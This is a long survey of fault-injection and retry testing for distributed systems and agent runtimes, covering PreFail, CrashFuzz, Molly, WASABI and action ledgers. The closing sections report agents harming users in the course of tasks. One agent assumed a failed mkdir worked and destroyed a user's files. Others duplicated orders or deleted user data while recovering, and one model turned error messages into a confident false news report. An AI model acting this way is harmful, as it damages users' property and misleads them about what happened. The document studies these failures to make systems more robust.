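The team connected PreFail to HDFS, Cassandra and ZooKeeper. With suitable rules, it found every bug that exhaustive testing found, 10 to 200 times faster. At that rate, the 80 hours FATE spent on its combinations would fall to between 24 minutes and 8 hours.

A comparison with exhaustive search shows that suitable rules exist, but testers have to choose their rules before they know where the bugs are. They also cannot check their choice against exhaustive search, because the rules are meant to avoid that search.

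Joshi and colleagues report 6 new bugs in the then-latest version of HDFS and 16 in an older version. The total of 22 matches the number the team gave in its talk on FATE, so the 16 are probably the bugs FATE had already exposed.

Testers must also decide how many faults to allow per run. In FATE's comparison of pruning with brute force, a third crash exposed nothing new. But roughly one in eleven of the 103 bugs in the 2018 study needed three or more crashes, so a tester who stopped at pairs would have missed them even with perfect timing. Testing triples takes many more runs, so it makes sense mainly for operations whose failure would do serious harm, such as losing data.

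### Targeted and random injection

Engineers at Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft and Amazon were already injecting faults at random when PreFail appeared. Random injection is simple to set up and needs no rules, but Joshi and colleagues warn that it can easily miss unusual fault scenarios.

The narrower the window in which a fault does harm, the more likely testing is to miss the bug. Writing or appending a block involves many operations on several machines, and crashes during many of those operations may trigger the same bug. The HDFS bug that lost recent changes after a restart occurred only if the namenode crashed in the very short time between emptying its log and putting the new image file in place.

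In *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) later gave random injection and their targeted tool, CrashFuzz, equal time on HDFS, HBase and ZooKeeper, each running on five nodes. Like PreFail, CrashFuzz builds longer sequences by adding one fault to a sequence it has already run. It chooses the next sequence based on which parts of the program each run executed, rather than on rules from the tester. It favours crashes at new places in the code and faults that occur during recovery.

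CrashFuzz counts an operation as recovery if its chain of calls was absent from the previous run, which lacked only the latest fault. PreFail finds its recovery path by removing whatever also appears in the clean run, which has no faults. After a second fault, CrashFuzz can therefore separate the new recovery from the one already under way, which a comparison with the clean run would not do.

The researchers gave each method 48 hours per system. They also tested a version of CrashFuzz that ran sequences in the order it had created them, without favouring any:

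| Method | Bugs found (of 5) | Bugs needing two faults (of 3) | Runs completed on HDFS | HDFS runs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0 | 303 | 21 |
| Brute force | 2 | 0 | 599 | 44 |
| CrashFuzz without priorities | 2 | 0 | 599 | 40 |
| CrashFuzz | 5 | 3 | 143 | 71 |

CrashFuzz completed the fewest runs on HDFS because its runs contained more faults and took longer, but half of them reached code that no earlier run had executed. One of the bugs that only CrashFuzz found destroyed a table in HBase. A client asked HBase to empty the table, which HBase does by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name. The master crashed after creating the new table's regions but before recording them in the index. Then the server holding the index crashed. The backup master took over, tried to finish emptying the table, and deleted it altogether.

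These results favour targeted injection, though less decisively than the table suggests. Five bugs is a small sample, and a method that chooses partly at random might do better or worse on another attempt. Brute force also had little chance to test pairs of faults, since it tests each fault alone first. The HBase workload performed about 600 disk and network operations and brute force completed only 371 runs, so it probably never tested a pair on that workload. The random tester injected up to ten faults at random times, and it might have found more bugs if limited to at most three, since few known bugs need ten.

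There are too many combinations to test them all, so some form of selection is necessary. The HDFS workload performed about 400 operations on each of five nodes, which gives 400² × 10 = 1.6 million ways to crash two different nodes. Running them all at the speed of the brute-force test would take more than 14 years.

There is also a theoretical argument for random testing. In *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, Majumdar and Niksic note that random tests work surprisingly well for network partitions, which split a cluster into groups of machines that cannot reach each other. They show that a small number of random tests is likely to cover every testing goal if each test is likely enough to cover any given one.

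The basic calculation is short. If there are M goals and a random test covers each with probability p, then the chance that k tests miss at least one goal is no more than:

M × (1 − p)^k

Suppose a bug appears only when a partition puts two particular machines on opposite sides. If a tester assigns each machine to a side by tossing a coin, the two are separated half the time, so p = ½ however large the cluster. A cluster of five machines has 10 possible pairs, and 10 random partitions have a more than 99% chance of separating every pair at least once. A cluster of 100 machines has 4,950 pairs, and 19 random partitions are enough to bring that chance above 99%.

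Random testing is usually less likely to find bugs that depend on the timing of a crash, because p may be tiny. The random tester completed 208 runs on HBase. If a bug appears in one run in 100, 208 runs have about an 88% chance of triggering it. If it appears in only one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 2%. So random testing can work well for partitions and badly for crashes in the middle of a recovery. Gao and colleagues based their pessimistic view of random exploration on a study of crashes, many of which had to happen at a particular moment.

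A reasonable plan is to start with random faults, which are easy to set up and quickly expose bugs that a fault can trigger at any point in a long period, and then use the remaining time for targeted faults. No experiment here shows whether testers should write rules for the second stage or let a tool such as CrashFuzz choose the faults. The CrashFuzz experiment did not include PreFail, and Gao and colleagues used their own brute-force tester in place of FATE, partly because FATE was unavailable.

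One clear advantage of CrashFuzz is that it can restart a crashed node during a test. According to Gao and colleagues, FATE and PreFail cannot inject restarts, although FATE restarts dead nodes after the workload finishes. Of the 103 bugs in the 2018 study, 66 needed at least one restart. In one ZooKeeper bug that CrashFuzz found, a node crashed, missed the deletion of a record, and restarted. It began answering requests before it had caught up with the other nodes, so a client read the deleted record.

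## Molly and WASABI: defeating redundancy and testing retries

FATE, PreFail and CrashFuzz all start from the operations at which a fault could occur. Many of those faults are harmless, because the result does not depend on the operation that fails. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) presents a method that avoids testing such faults, and a tool, Molly, that carries it out. The method starts from a correct result and works backwards through its lineage, which is the record of all the data and messages that led to it.

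### Breaking every route to a correct result

A fault-tolerant system has more than one way to reach the same result. If a program writes every order to two disks, an order disappears only when both writes fail. Alvaro (2015), in *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems*, describes how Molly searches for faults that defeat all the ways at once:

1. It runs the program without faults and records how the correct result came about.
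2. From this record, it lists every chain of events that was enough to produce the result.
3. A solver looks for sets of faults that break every chain on the list, within limits set by the tester.
4. Molly runs the program again with each of these sets. If the result is wrong, it has found a bug. If the result is still correct, the program must have used a chain that was not on the list, such as a retry. Molly adds this chain and returns to step 3.

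The solver is a standard program that finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Once it finds no more sets of faults to test, no permitted combination can prevent the result, and Molly stops.

### One message and one retry

Suppose machine A must send a message to machines B and C. At step 1 it sends each a copy, and at step 3 it sends a second copy to any machine that has not confirmed the first. The rule is that if any working machine ends up with the message, every working machine must have it. The tester lets Molly lose messages during steps 1 and 2 and permanently crash one machine.

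| Run | Faults | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | B and C receive their first copies |
| 2 | The network loses B's first copy | A sends a second copy, and B receives it |
| 3 | The network loses B's first copy, and A crashes at step 3 before sending the second | C has the message, but B never gets it |

After the first run, the list contains only one chain that brings the message to B, so losing the first copy looks like enough to break the rule. The second run adds the retry to the list. To keep the message from B, the faults must now satisfy this formula:

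L1 AND (L2 OR X)

L1 means that the network loses the first copy, L2 that it loses the second, and X that A crashes before sending the second. The tester's limits rule out L2, because the network loses nothing after step 2. That leaves L1 together with X, and the third run confirms that this breaks the rule. (Crashing A at the very start would also keep the message from B, but C would not get it either. The rule would then hold, so Molly skips this case.)

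A's crash is a fault during recovery, and the two faults are dependent because A sends a second copy only if B has not confirmed the first. FATE's brute-force search could also find this pair of faults, but it would run many combinations that cannot affect the result.

More retries by A would not fix the problem, since they all stop if A crashes. The programmer could instead have every machine that receives the message keep sending it to the others. When Alvaro tested such a version, the record of a single run without faults was enough to show that no permitted combination of faults could break the rule. An older broadcast protocol has each machine pass the message on only when it first receives it. This works if machines crash but the network loses no messages, and Molly quickly made it fail by dropping messages. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the protocol's designers had assumed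 different faults from the ones that occurred.

### What Molly found

Alvaro reports that Molly found critical bugs in 7 of 14 programs. All seven flaws were already known or easy to predict. Three of the seven programs were versions of the broadcast example, and three were protocols from the database literature with well-documented weaknesses. The last was a model of Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs and keeps copies of them on several machines. Kyle Kingsbury had already found the Kafka bug through experience and intuition, and Alvaro wanted to see whether a tool could find it too.

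One of Kafka's three machines is the leader, which confirms a write once every machine on a list of up-to-date copies has stored it. In the failure, a network break cuts off the other two machines from the leader and from ZooKeeper, which maintains the list. ZooKeeper removes them, leaving only the leader on the list. The leader then accepts a write, confirms it immediately and crashes. The confirmed write is lost, although Kafka, with three copies, should have survived the crash of any one machine. Shortening the list was a sensible response to the network break, and each component worked as designed. The failure came from combining them, and it required a second fault while the system was running on one copy.

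Three-phase commit, a database protocol, failed in a similar way. It is supposed to make several machines either all carry out a transaction or all cancel it. When one machine crashed, the coordinator decided to cancel. The network then lost the coordinator's messages to two other machines, which concluded that the coordinator had crashed and carried out the transaction. Alvaro considers this outcome arguably worse than the problem the protocol was meant to solve, in which machines waited forever.

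To see how much the backward reasoning helped, Alvaro also had Molly choose faults at random, 25 times for each program:

| Program | Runs until the bug appeared, random (average) | Runs, Molly |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast without retries | 4 | 2 |
| Broadcast with retries by A only | 75 | 3 |
| Older broadcast protocol | 116 | 5 |
| Two-phase commit | 5 | 2 |
| Two-phase commit, extended | 9 | 3 |
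| Three-phase commit | 41 | 55 |
| Kafka | 1,183 | 38 |

Molly needed less than a twentieth as many runs as the random tester for three of the programs, but the random tester was quicker for three-phase commit and eventually found every bug. Alvaro attributes this partly to Molly's simplified simulation, which the random tester also used.

Random testing, however, cannot show that a program has no bugs, which gives Molly a clear advantage. For Flux, a protocol that keeps two copies of a data-processing program in step, Molly needed 187 runs to rule out about 6 × 10^76 combinations of faults. The guarantee covers a 41-line model of Flux in Dedalus, a language for describing distributed programs, with one set of inputs and a limited number of steps. It does not cover mistakes that programmers make when they turn the protocol into a full system.

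The simulation also delivers messages in a fixed order and never restarts crashed machines. Most of the crash-recovery bugs in Gao and colleagues' 2018 study needed a restart, so Molly would have missed them.

Retries are subtler to handle because A retries when no confirmation arrives, and a record of events contains only what did happen. Molly can ignore such missing events, which is fast but gives up the guarantee. It can instead assume that any earlier event that might have prevented the confirmation did so, which preserves the guarantee but may produce more combinations to run.

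### Lineage at Netflix

In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe how they adapted the method to Netflix. Netflix already injected faults into its live service, but engineers chose the faults at random or by intuition. Molly itself was unsuitable because it accepts only programs written in Dedalus, and Netflix had far too many programs to rewrite.

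The team replaced the detailed lineage with traces that Netflix already collected, which show the services that helped answer a user's request. Backups do not run when everything works, so they are missing from a normal trace, and the tool had to discover them by experiment. For example, a cache normally supplied the list of videos that members see when they open the application. When the tool disabled this cache, another service compiled the list from several sources, and the request succeeded. From then on, the tool disabled the cache only together with some part of its backup.

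Deciding whether a request had succeeded was also harder than in a simulation. Some services returned the standard success code even when the user saw an error, so the team relied on reports from users' devices. Some injected faults also disabled this reporting, so the team treated a missing report as a failure. They counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

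The team also could not repeat a live request exactly, because the services' data and software changed constantly. So they grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated each new request in a group as a repeat of the earlier ones. A classifier predicted each request's group from details such as the type of device.

The main trial covered the request that starts the application. In just under 200 experiments, the tool found 11 new critical failures that could stop users from watching videos, several of which needed a combination of faults. In a talk on the project, Alvaro and Andrus compare the 200 experiments with the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible combinations of faults in roughly 100 services. Most of those combinations involve dozens of simultaneous faults, which nobody would test. A fairer comparison is with the 4,950 possible pairs of faults, and 200 is still a small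 fraction of that. But the team did not run the same number of experiments with random injection, so it is unknown how many of the 11 failures random injection would have found.

A solver also determines only where to inject faults. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019), which adapts the method to applications made of many small services, notes that each location can receive different faults. For example, a service may have a good backup for an aborted call but none for a delayed message.

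### Seventy bugs in retry code

In the broadcast example, the retry itself worked. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) examined 70 retry bugs from popular Java systems for storing and processing data, including HDFS, HBase and Kafka.

| Decision | What went wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | The program retried a permanent error or gave up on a temporary one | 17 |
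| | The retry was missing or switched off | 8 |
| When to retry | There was no pause between attempts | 10 |
| | The limit on attempts was missing or wrong | 13 |
| How to retry | The program did not clean up after the failed attempt | 12 |
| | It lost track of the work it was retrying | 8 |
| | Other | 2 |

Whether an error is worth retrying often depends on code that somebody else maintains. A new version of ZooKeeper introduced an exception for requests that timed out. HBase did not treat it as temporary, and its developers took more than a year to notice. Hadoop had the opposite bug. It correctly gave up when a user lacked permission to open a file, but other parts of the code wrapped this exception inside a more general one, which Hadoop always retried.

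A retry limit can also fail because of a small mistake. HDFS stopped retrying one kind of job when the number of attempts equalled a configured maximum. If an administrator set the maximum to a negative number, the count never equalled it, so the retries never stopped. Missing pauses between retries are dangerous because rapid retries can overload a server, as in the metastable failures described earlier.

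Retrying an operation incorrectly can damage data. HBase empties a table in several steps, one of which creates a new set of files. If this step failed halfway, HBase retried it without deleting the files it had already created. Every retry then failed because those files existed. The step was not idempotent, meaning that doing it twice did not have the same effect as doing it once.

### Finding the retries and making them run

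Stoica and colleagues built a tool, WASABI, to look for all three kinds of mistake. A simple retry in Python might look like this:

```
for attempt in range(max_attempts):
    try:
        return connect(server)
    except ConnectionError:
        sleep(1)
```

WASABI first has to find retry code, which is difficult because many loops catch exceptions without retrying anything. For example, a program may work through a list of files and skip any that it cannot open. In 45% of the cases studied, the program retried without a loop, either by putting the failed task back in a queue or by staying at the same step of a longer procedure so that the step would run again.

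WASABI finds retries in two ways. CodeQL, a program for searching code, finds loops that can continue after an exception and that contain "retry" or "retries" in a name or a piece of text. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, reads the code one file at a time and looks for retries of any form. In eight systems, together they identified 323 places, 239 of them loops. CodeQL found 205 of the loops and GPT-4 found 140. Most of what GPT-4 missed was in large files, a weakness that newer models may not share.

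WASABI then uses the systems' existing unit tests. Depending on the system, 4% to 27% of the tests reach code that can retry, but almost none trigger a retry, because the necessary errors rarely occur during testing. WASABI therefore raises the errors itself, which in the code above would mean raising `ConnectionError` just before the call to `connect`. It runs each chosen test once with a single exception, to see whether the program continues correctly after a retry, and once with up to 100, to see whether the program ever gives up. Some developers had reduced the number of retries to keep their tests short, so WASABI restores the normal settings first.

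A unit test written for another purpose may not detect a bad retry, so WASABI adds three checks. It reports a missing limit if the program makes 100 attempts or continues for more than 15 minutes, and a missing pause if nothing delays the next attempt. It also reports a possible bug if the test ends with a different exception from the injected one. If the test ends with the injected exception, the program has probably just given up and passed the error on, which is often correct.

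This last check exposed a defect in an HDFS error handler. WASABI injected a network error before HDFS had created all the objects involved in an operation. The handler tried to log their state and crashed because one of them did not exist.

### Bugs and false alarms

Unit tests cannot show whether an error was worth retrying, and many do not reach the retry code. WASABI therefore also searches for bugs without running the program. It uses GPT-4 to check whether each retry has a pause and a limit, and CodeQL to find exceptions that lead to a retry in some parts of a system but not others. One ZooKeeper exception led to a retry in 17 of the 20 places where a retry loop caught it, so the other three may be bugs.

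| Method | Reports | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests with injected exceptions | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 | 60 |
| CodeQL comparing exceptions | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Total without duplicates | 191 | 109 | 82 |

The researchers examined the reports themselves to decide which were real. The unit tests and GPT-4 found only 20 bugs in common, so neither could have replaced the other. GPT-4 cost about $8 per system, and testing took about ten hours for most systems and nearly twenty for HBase.

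A false-alarm rate of 43% is harder to accept, since a developer has to investigate every report. In 29 of GPT-4's 60 false alarms, the code did not contain a retry, which is easy to check. Some reports from the tests correctly described harmless behaviour. For example, HDFS sometimes retries without a pause because it is contacting a different machine and does not need to wait.

WASABI was much worse at finding mistakes in how to retry than at finding other bugs. These mistakes made up 22 of the 70 bugs in the study but only 5 of the 109 that WASABI found. Pauses between retries and limits on their number look much the same in every program, whereas the right way to clean up after a failed attempt depends on what the program was doing. Coverage was also limited, as the tests with injected exceptions reached only 135 of the 323 retries.

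Even 100 exceptions in a row imitate only one persistent fault, such as a server that stays unreachable, so they do not test a fault during recovery in the sense used here. In the HBase case where regions stayed locked, a second server crashed while taking over from the first, and repeating the first error would not have exposed that bug. WASABI finds handler defects. To inject a different second fault, a tester has to combine WASABI's list of retries with something like PreFail.

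### Other ways to choose the fault

Legolas, a 2024 tool, focuses on partial failures, in which a system keeps running but part of it no longer works properly. According to Stoica and colleagues, it throws exceptions inside the program, as WASABI does, but times them to cover as many of the system's abstract states as possible. An abstract state is a rough summary of what the program is doing, such as starting up or serving requests. The timing matters because the same disk error may be harmless in one state and leave a thread stuck in another. Legolas does not need to identify the code that performs retries, but it has to run the whole system rather than unit tests, and it relies on existing checkers to detect problems.

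Rainmaker, which Stoica and colleagues also describe, tests programs that depend on cloud services. It intercepts the programs' requests and injects temporary errors, then uses the assertions in existing tests to detect problems such as data that silently differs from what a program expects.

Language models can also write the faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares this approach with ProFIPy, a tool that follows fixed rules, on the cloud software OpenStack. Both methods change the program's code to imitate programming mistakes, whereas FATE and Molly imitate broken machines and networks. The language model's faults caused a wider range of failures and did not require a separate rule for each type of mistake. ProFIPy's faults were easier to control and repeat, and more of them spread to other components or let the program keep running. The experiment did not target recovery code,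 but faults that let the program keep running would be useful for testing it, because a program that crashes at once may never reach its retry or backup.

### What a tester must know in advance

| Tool | What it needs | How it recognises a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Molly | A definition of the correct result, a record of what led to it, and limits on the faults | The result is wrong |
| WASABI | The location of the retry code and unit tests that reach it | Endless attempts, no pause, or an unexpected exception |
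| Legolas | The system's abstract states and tests of the whole system | Existing checkers report a crash or partial failure |

WASABI requires the least from its users because its checks apply to almost any program, but those checks don't take the program's purpose into account. In the online shop, the defective handler logged the disk error and confirmed the order anyway. The handler contained no retry, so WASABI would have had nothing to test. Molly would need a model of the shop and a rule that every confirmed order must be on a working disk. It would then find that the order depended entirely on the write to disk A, and the next run would expose the bug.

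With the sound handler, Molly would find the write to disk B and try to make both disks fail. If the tester allowed two faults, Molly would report the lost order as a bug, even if the designers had only promised to survive the loss of one disk. The tester therefore has to set the limit on faults to match that promise.

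## Interrupted tool calls in the software around an agent

An agent runtime is ordinary code, so Yuan and colleagues' findings about error handlers apply more directly to it than to the model. A tool such as Aspirator could check the runtime's error handlers, and a tool such as WASABI could check its retries.

Studies of bug reports support this view. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks for building agents. General programming mistakes caused 52% of them, and problems specific to agents caused 22%. Only 31% of fixes to the infrastructure layer, which runs the agent's main loop, came with a test, the lowest share for any layer. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed issues from four agent projects and found that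 only 255 (8%) depended on a particular response from the model. Neither study counts error-handling bugs separately, so nobody knows whether anything like the 92% figure for error handling holds for agent runtimes.

Some individual cases resemble error-handling faults in other software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, an automated edit made eight scripts use a Python module without importing it. Each script raised an error, and a handler responded by skipping the check that the edit had added.

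The software around an agent can also mishandle an error by passing it to the model as data. In another of Wu's incidents, a job stored the error messages from a failed request in the place meant for findings from the user's notes. The model turned them into a confident report on a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the runtime sent the report to the user.

### Paid but not confirmed

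Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier $200. The service makes the payment, but the runtime crashes before the confirmation arrives. After restarting, the runtime cannot tell whether it crashed before or after the payment. Retrying may pay the supplier twice, while assuming success may hide that the supplier was never paid.

Software for running long tasks in recorded steps has the same problem. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker program that finishes a step but crashes just before reporting it. The record shows no result, so the system runs the step again, which could charge a customer twice. In AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, an interrupted step also runs again by default. Developers can instead have the software save a note before the step starts and report an interruption if it later finds the note without a result. This avoids repeating the step,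 but the payment may never be made. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* and the documentation from Mistral AI and LangChain likewise leave it to developers to make their steps safe to repeat.

### Ledger, key and reconciliation

Three mechanisms can help the runtime with the $200 payment, and each does a different job.

An action ledger is a record that the runtime keeps on disk. Before sending the request for payment 17, for example, the runtime writes that the payment is in progress, and after the confirmation it marks the payment as completed. If it crashes in between, the unfinished entry shows which payment is in doubt. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, distinguishes three cases. If there is no entry, the runtime never sent the request. If an entry exists but sending had certainly not begun, the runtime can safely cancel it. Otherwise the outcome is unknown, and a timeout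 or a crash never counts as evidence that the action did not happen.

Target-side idempotency means that the payment service recognises a repeated request. The runtime attaches a key to payment 17, and the service stores the key with the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without moving any money. This works only while the service keeps the key. Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests* states that keys can be removed once they are 24 hours old, and that reusing a removed key creates a new payment. A runtime that resumes after a two-day outage could therefore still pay twice.

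During reconciliation, the restarted runtime checks its unfinished entries against the service's records. If the records include payment 17, the runtime marks that entry as completed. If they show that the service did not make the payment, the runtime can send the request again. If they don't show either way, the entry stays unresolved.

### Testing the mechanisms separately

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Song Xu built a runtime with all three mechanisms and compared it with simpler versions:

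| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fail-open | Carries out actions even without valid authorisation, and keeps no lasting record |
| Fail-closed | Refuses unauthorised actions, but keeps no lasting record |
| Logging | Refuses unauthorised actions, and saves authorisations and an ordinary log to disk |
| Full | Adds a ledger, keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence of each action |
| Full without ledger | Lacks the ledger entries and the checks that rely on them |
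| Full without reconciliation | Does not check the target's records after a crash |
| Full without seals | Does not protect its evidence against tampering |

The last three are ablations, meaning versions that lack one part so that the experimenter can see what the part contributes. (The version without a ledger lacks four related features, so its results cannot show which of them matters.)

Xu injected ten classes of fault, which fall around the action as follows:

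| Time | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Invalid authorisation; a crash after the ledger entry; a crash just before the action takes effect |
| After the action | A lost or delayed reply; a crash before the ledger shows completion; an error while saving the evidence; an error while completing the ledger entry |
| Other | A pause or forced stop; a replayed request; tampering with the evidence |

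The requests came from two language models, which each answered 24 constructed cases twice. Xu saved these 96 responses beforehand and replayed them to every version, so differences between versions could not come from the models' varying answers. The target was a small database that could add an alert, update a ticket, or move a case from one state to another. It kept its own record of every operation, separate from the runtime's ledger. A runtime that wrongly recorded an action as done, or as not done, could therefore not hide the mistake. The study ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, and these counts were the same on both:

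| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an unauthorised action | 0 of 100 | Fail-open: 100 of 100 |
| Repeated an action after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | Each of the three simpler versions: 117 of 200 |
| Recovered correctly | 300 of 300 | Without ledger: 200 of 300 |
| Could not tell whether the action had happened | 0 of 100 | Without reconciliation: 100 of 100 |
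| Detected tampering | 89 of 89 | Without seals: 0 of 89 |

The results for the version without reconciliation explain the paper's title. This version never repeated an action in the 200 crash and replay trials, because the keys still worked. But after each of the 100 crashes that followed an action, it could not determine what had happened. In the payment example, the supplier would receive $200 once, and the runtime's entry for payment 17 would stay unfinished indefinitely.

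The version with an ordinary log repeated as many actions as the two versions without a log, and it ran at about half the speed of the fail-closed version. A log of past actions prevents a second payment only if something checks it before the request goes out.

The figure of 117 depends on the kinds of action in the test. Xu could not verify the lost and delayed replies in the original trials, so he ran a supplement for them, in which the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions and the full version repeated none. The 66 were all the alerts and ticket updates. None of the 34 case transitions happened twice, because the database blocked any transition for a case that had already left its starting state. A payment service that pays only invoices marked "unpaid" would give the same protection without a key. Repeating a ticket update can also be harmless, since writing the same text twice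 leaves the same ticket, but repeating a payment costs money.

The full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the fail-open one: 42 versus 319 on Linux, and 3 versus 21 on Windows. On Windows, its median delay was 91 milliseconds longer, which matters little if a model takes several seconds to generate each request, but the difference grew to 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. The Windows machine wrote to an external USB disk, and the study did not measure how much each mechanism contributed to the delay.

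### When the runtime cannot save its evidence

The full version did worst when the injected fault interrupted the saving of evidence. The runtime saves a record of each action after carrying it out, and marks the action as completed only once that record is safely on disk. On each platform, Xu made the save fail at four different points, 25 times each. The evidence survived faults at the first point, while the runtime was writing the record's contents. It was missing after faults at the other three points, so 75 of the 100 trials on each platform ended with the action unresolved, even after an attempt at recovery.

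The failed write affected the machinery that recovery depends on. It was the first outside fault in these runs, and the runtime responded as its designer intended, so by the definitions used here it was neither a handler defect nor a fault during recovery.

This weakness is hard to remove because the payment and the runtime's record of it are in different places. The runtime can record only an intention before the payment, and the write after it can fail. A second copy of the evidence on another disk would make a loss less likely, but that write can fail as well. Removing the seals eliminates only one of the three vulnerable points, and evidence was still missing in 50 of the 75 comparable trials. The runtime could accept the payment service's record as evidence, but it would have to trust the service. It could also mark payments as completed without evidence, but then some entries in its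 ledger could not be checked. Xu treats the choice between stopping and proceeding as a policy that designers should make explicit.

Error-recovery code can itself contain ordinary bugs. In Wu's system, a new retry helper, written to fix one silent failure, passed on an exit code that silently stopped twenty of the scripts using it partway through. Of the 827 automatic checks meant to detect such problems, 67 had been executing an empty string for months and passing every time. A developer noticed only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which did not detect the fault. Wu studied only failures that began silently, so these cases do not show how common such bugs are.

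A retry can also do harm when it works as written. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including one for billing, and added a common kind of automatic retry beneath the model. The retry repeated requests that had timed out or returned a server error, up to three times, without showing the model the error. With the retry, the share of tasks completed with no repeated action fell from 72% to 50% in runs with an injected fault. Each time a reply was lost after the action had happened, the retry performed the action again before the model could check whether it had gone through.

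### Requests that arrive late

Xu tested one runtime on a single machine at a time, with a target that honoured the runtime's keys. Many outside services accept no keys, and a request can still be in transit when the runtime abandons it.

Checking before a retry often helps. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports substantially fewer duplicates with a wrapper that reads the state of the outside system before allowing a second attempt. But Li proves that checking alone cannot be enough if there is no limit on how late a request may arrive. When the $200 request times out, the network may have lost it, or it may be in a queue and go through after the runtime has stopped waiting. Until it goes through, every check finds no payment in either case. To ensure that the supplier is paid if the request was lost, the runtime must send a second one,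 so it will pay twice if the first was only delayed.

Waiting longer before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. When requests in Li's simulation arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes raised the rate of exactly-once success to 99%. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved only 84%. When a layer of software automatically attached a key to every request, the rate was 94% and the average task took a minute and a half. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first request had no key or the retry had a new one.

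### Recognising the same action

Keys and ledgers both rely on the runtime recognising that two requests are for the same action. This was easy in Xu's study because the runtime assigned each saved response a fixed identifier and no model was running that could rephrase it. The study therefore does not test how a model reasons after an error. When a runtime shows the model the error, as in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the model may respond with a different request.

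*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recorded runs in which agents wrote short programs to operate simulated applications, mostly a shop. A program might add a product to the cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The agent would rewrite the program and run it again, although the first two steps had already taken effect. Of 143 such interruptions with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Twenty of these duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The errors came from the agents' own code, not from fault injection.

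The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the runtime had identified actions by their content and blocked exact or near repeats. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. However, in 30 of the recorded runs it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied the cart after a rejected order needs to add the same product again, but a ledger that compares only content would match this as a duplicate.

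Letting the model label its own actions did not help in a 17-run pilot, because the model tended to give a repeated action a new label. Stronger models may do better, since the pilot used one small model and only 9 of the 200 runs in the main sample came from models released in 2026. But no label or ledger would have stopped the six new mistakes, because the runtime had no earlier action to compare them with.

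## How language-model agents recover from a single error

When the runtime passes a trivial error to the model, a bad decision by the model can turn it into a serious loss. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost files this way in July 2025 while trying Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, which runs commands on the user's computer.

Gupta asked the agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder, according to a Mashable report that Slashdot carried. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but no folder appeared. The agent then began moving files into the folder as if it existed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*.

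A report in the AI Incident Database explains why this destroyed them. On Windows, the `move` command puts a file into the destination if that is an existing folder. If nothing with that name exists, the command renames the file instead. With three files, the sequence would be:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| Create the folder | No folder appears |
| Move file 1 | File 1 takes the name meant for the folder |
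| Move file 2 | File 2 takes the same name and overwrites file 1 |
| Move file 3 | File 3 overwrites file 2 |

Only the last file survives. The agent then tried to put the files back and failed.

The published accounts agree on this sequence, but they rest on Gupta's GitHub post, which ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* says has since been deleted. The failure of `mkdir` is an inference from the missing folder, and the agent's review of its commands concluded only that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently".

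The missing folder caused Gupta no problems until the agent started moving files. Like the shop's defective handler, the agent treated a failed step as a success. Listing the directory before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing.

### Errors that agents notice

One incident cannot show how often agents miss an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured this on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which simulates services such as a file system, a travel-booking site and a trading account. In each task, a scripted user makes several requests in turn, typically five. A layer between the agent and its tools injected one of four faults:

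- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** a tool disappears, and calls to it return an error.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects a call because it does not recognise one of the arguments.
- **Wrong value:** the call succeeds but returns false data in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The wrong value is a silent fault, because no error message comes with it.

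Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and a "thinking" and an ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The first model in each pair reasons at length before it acts. A separate language model read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which runs contained a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 cases both judged.

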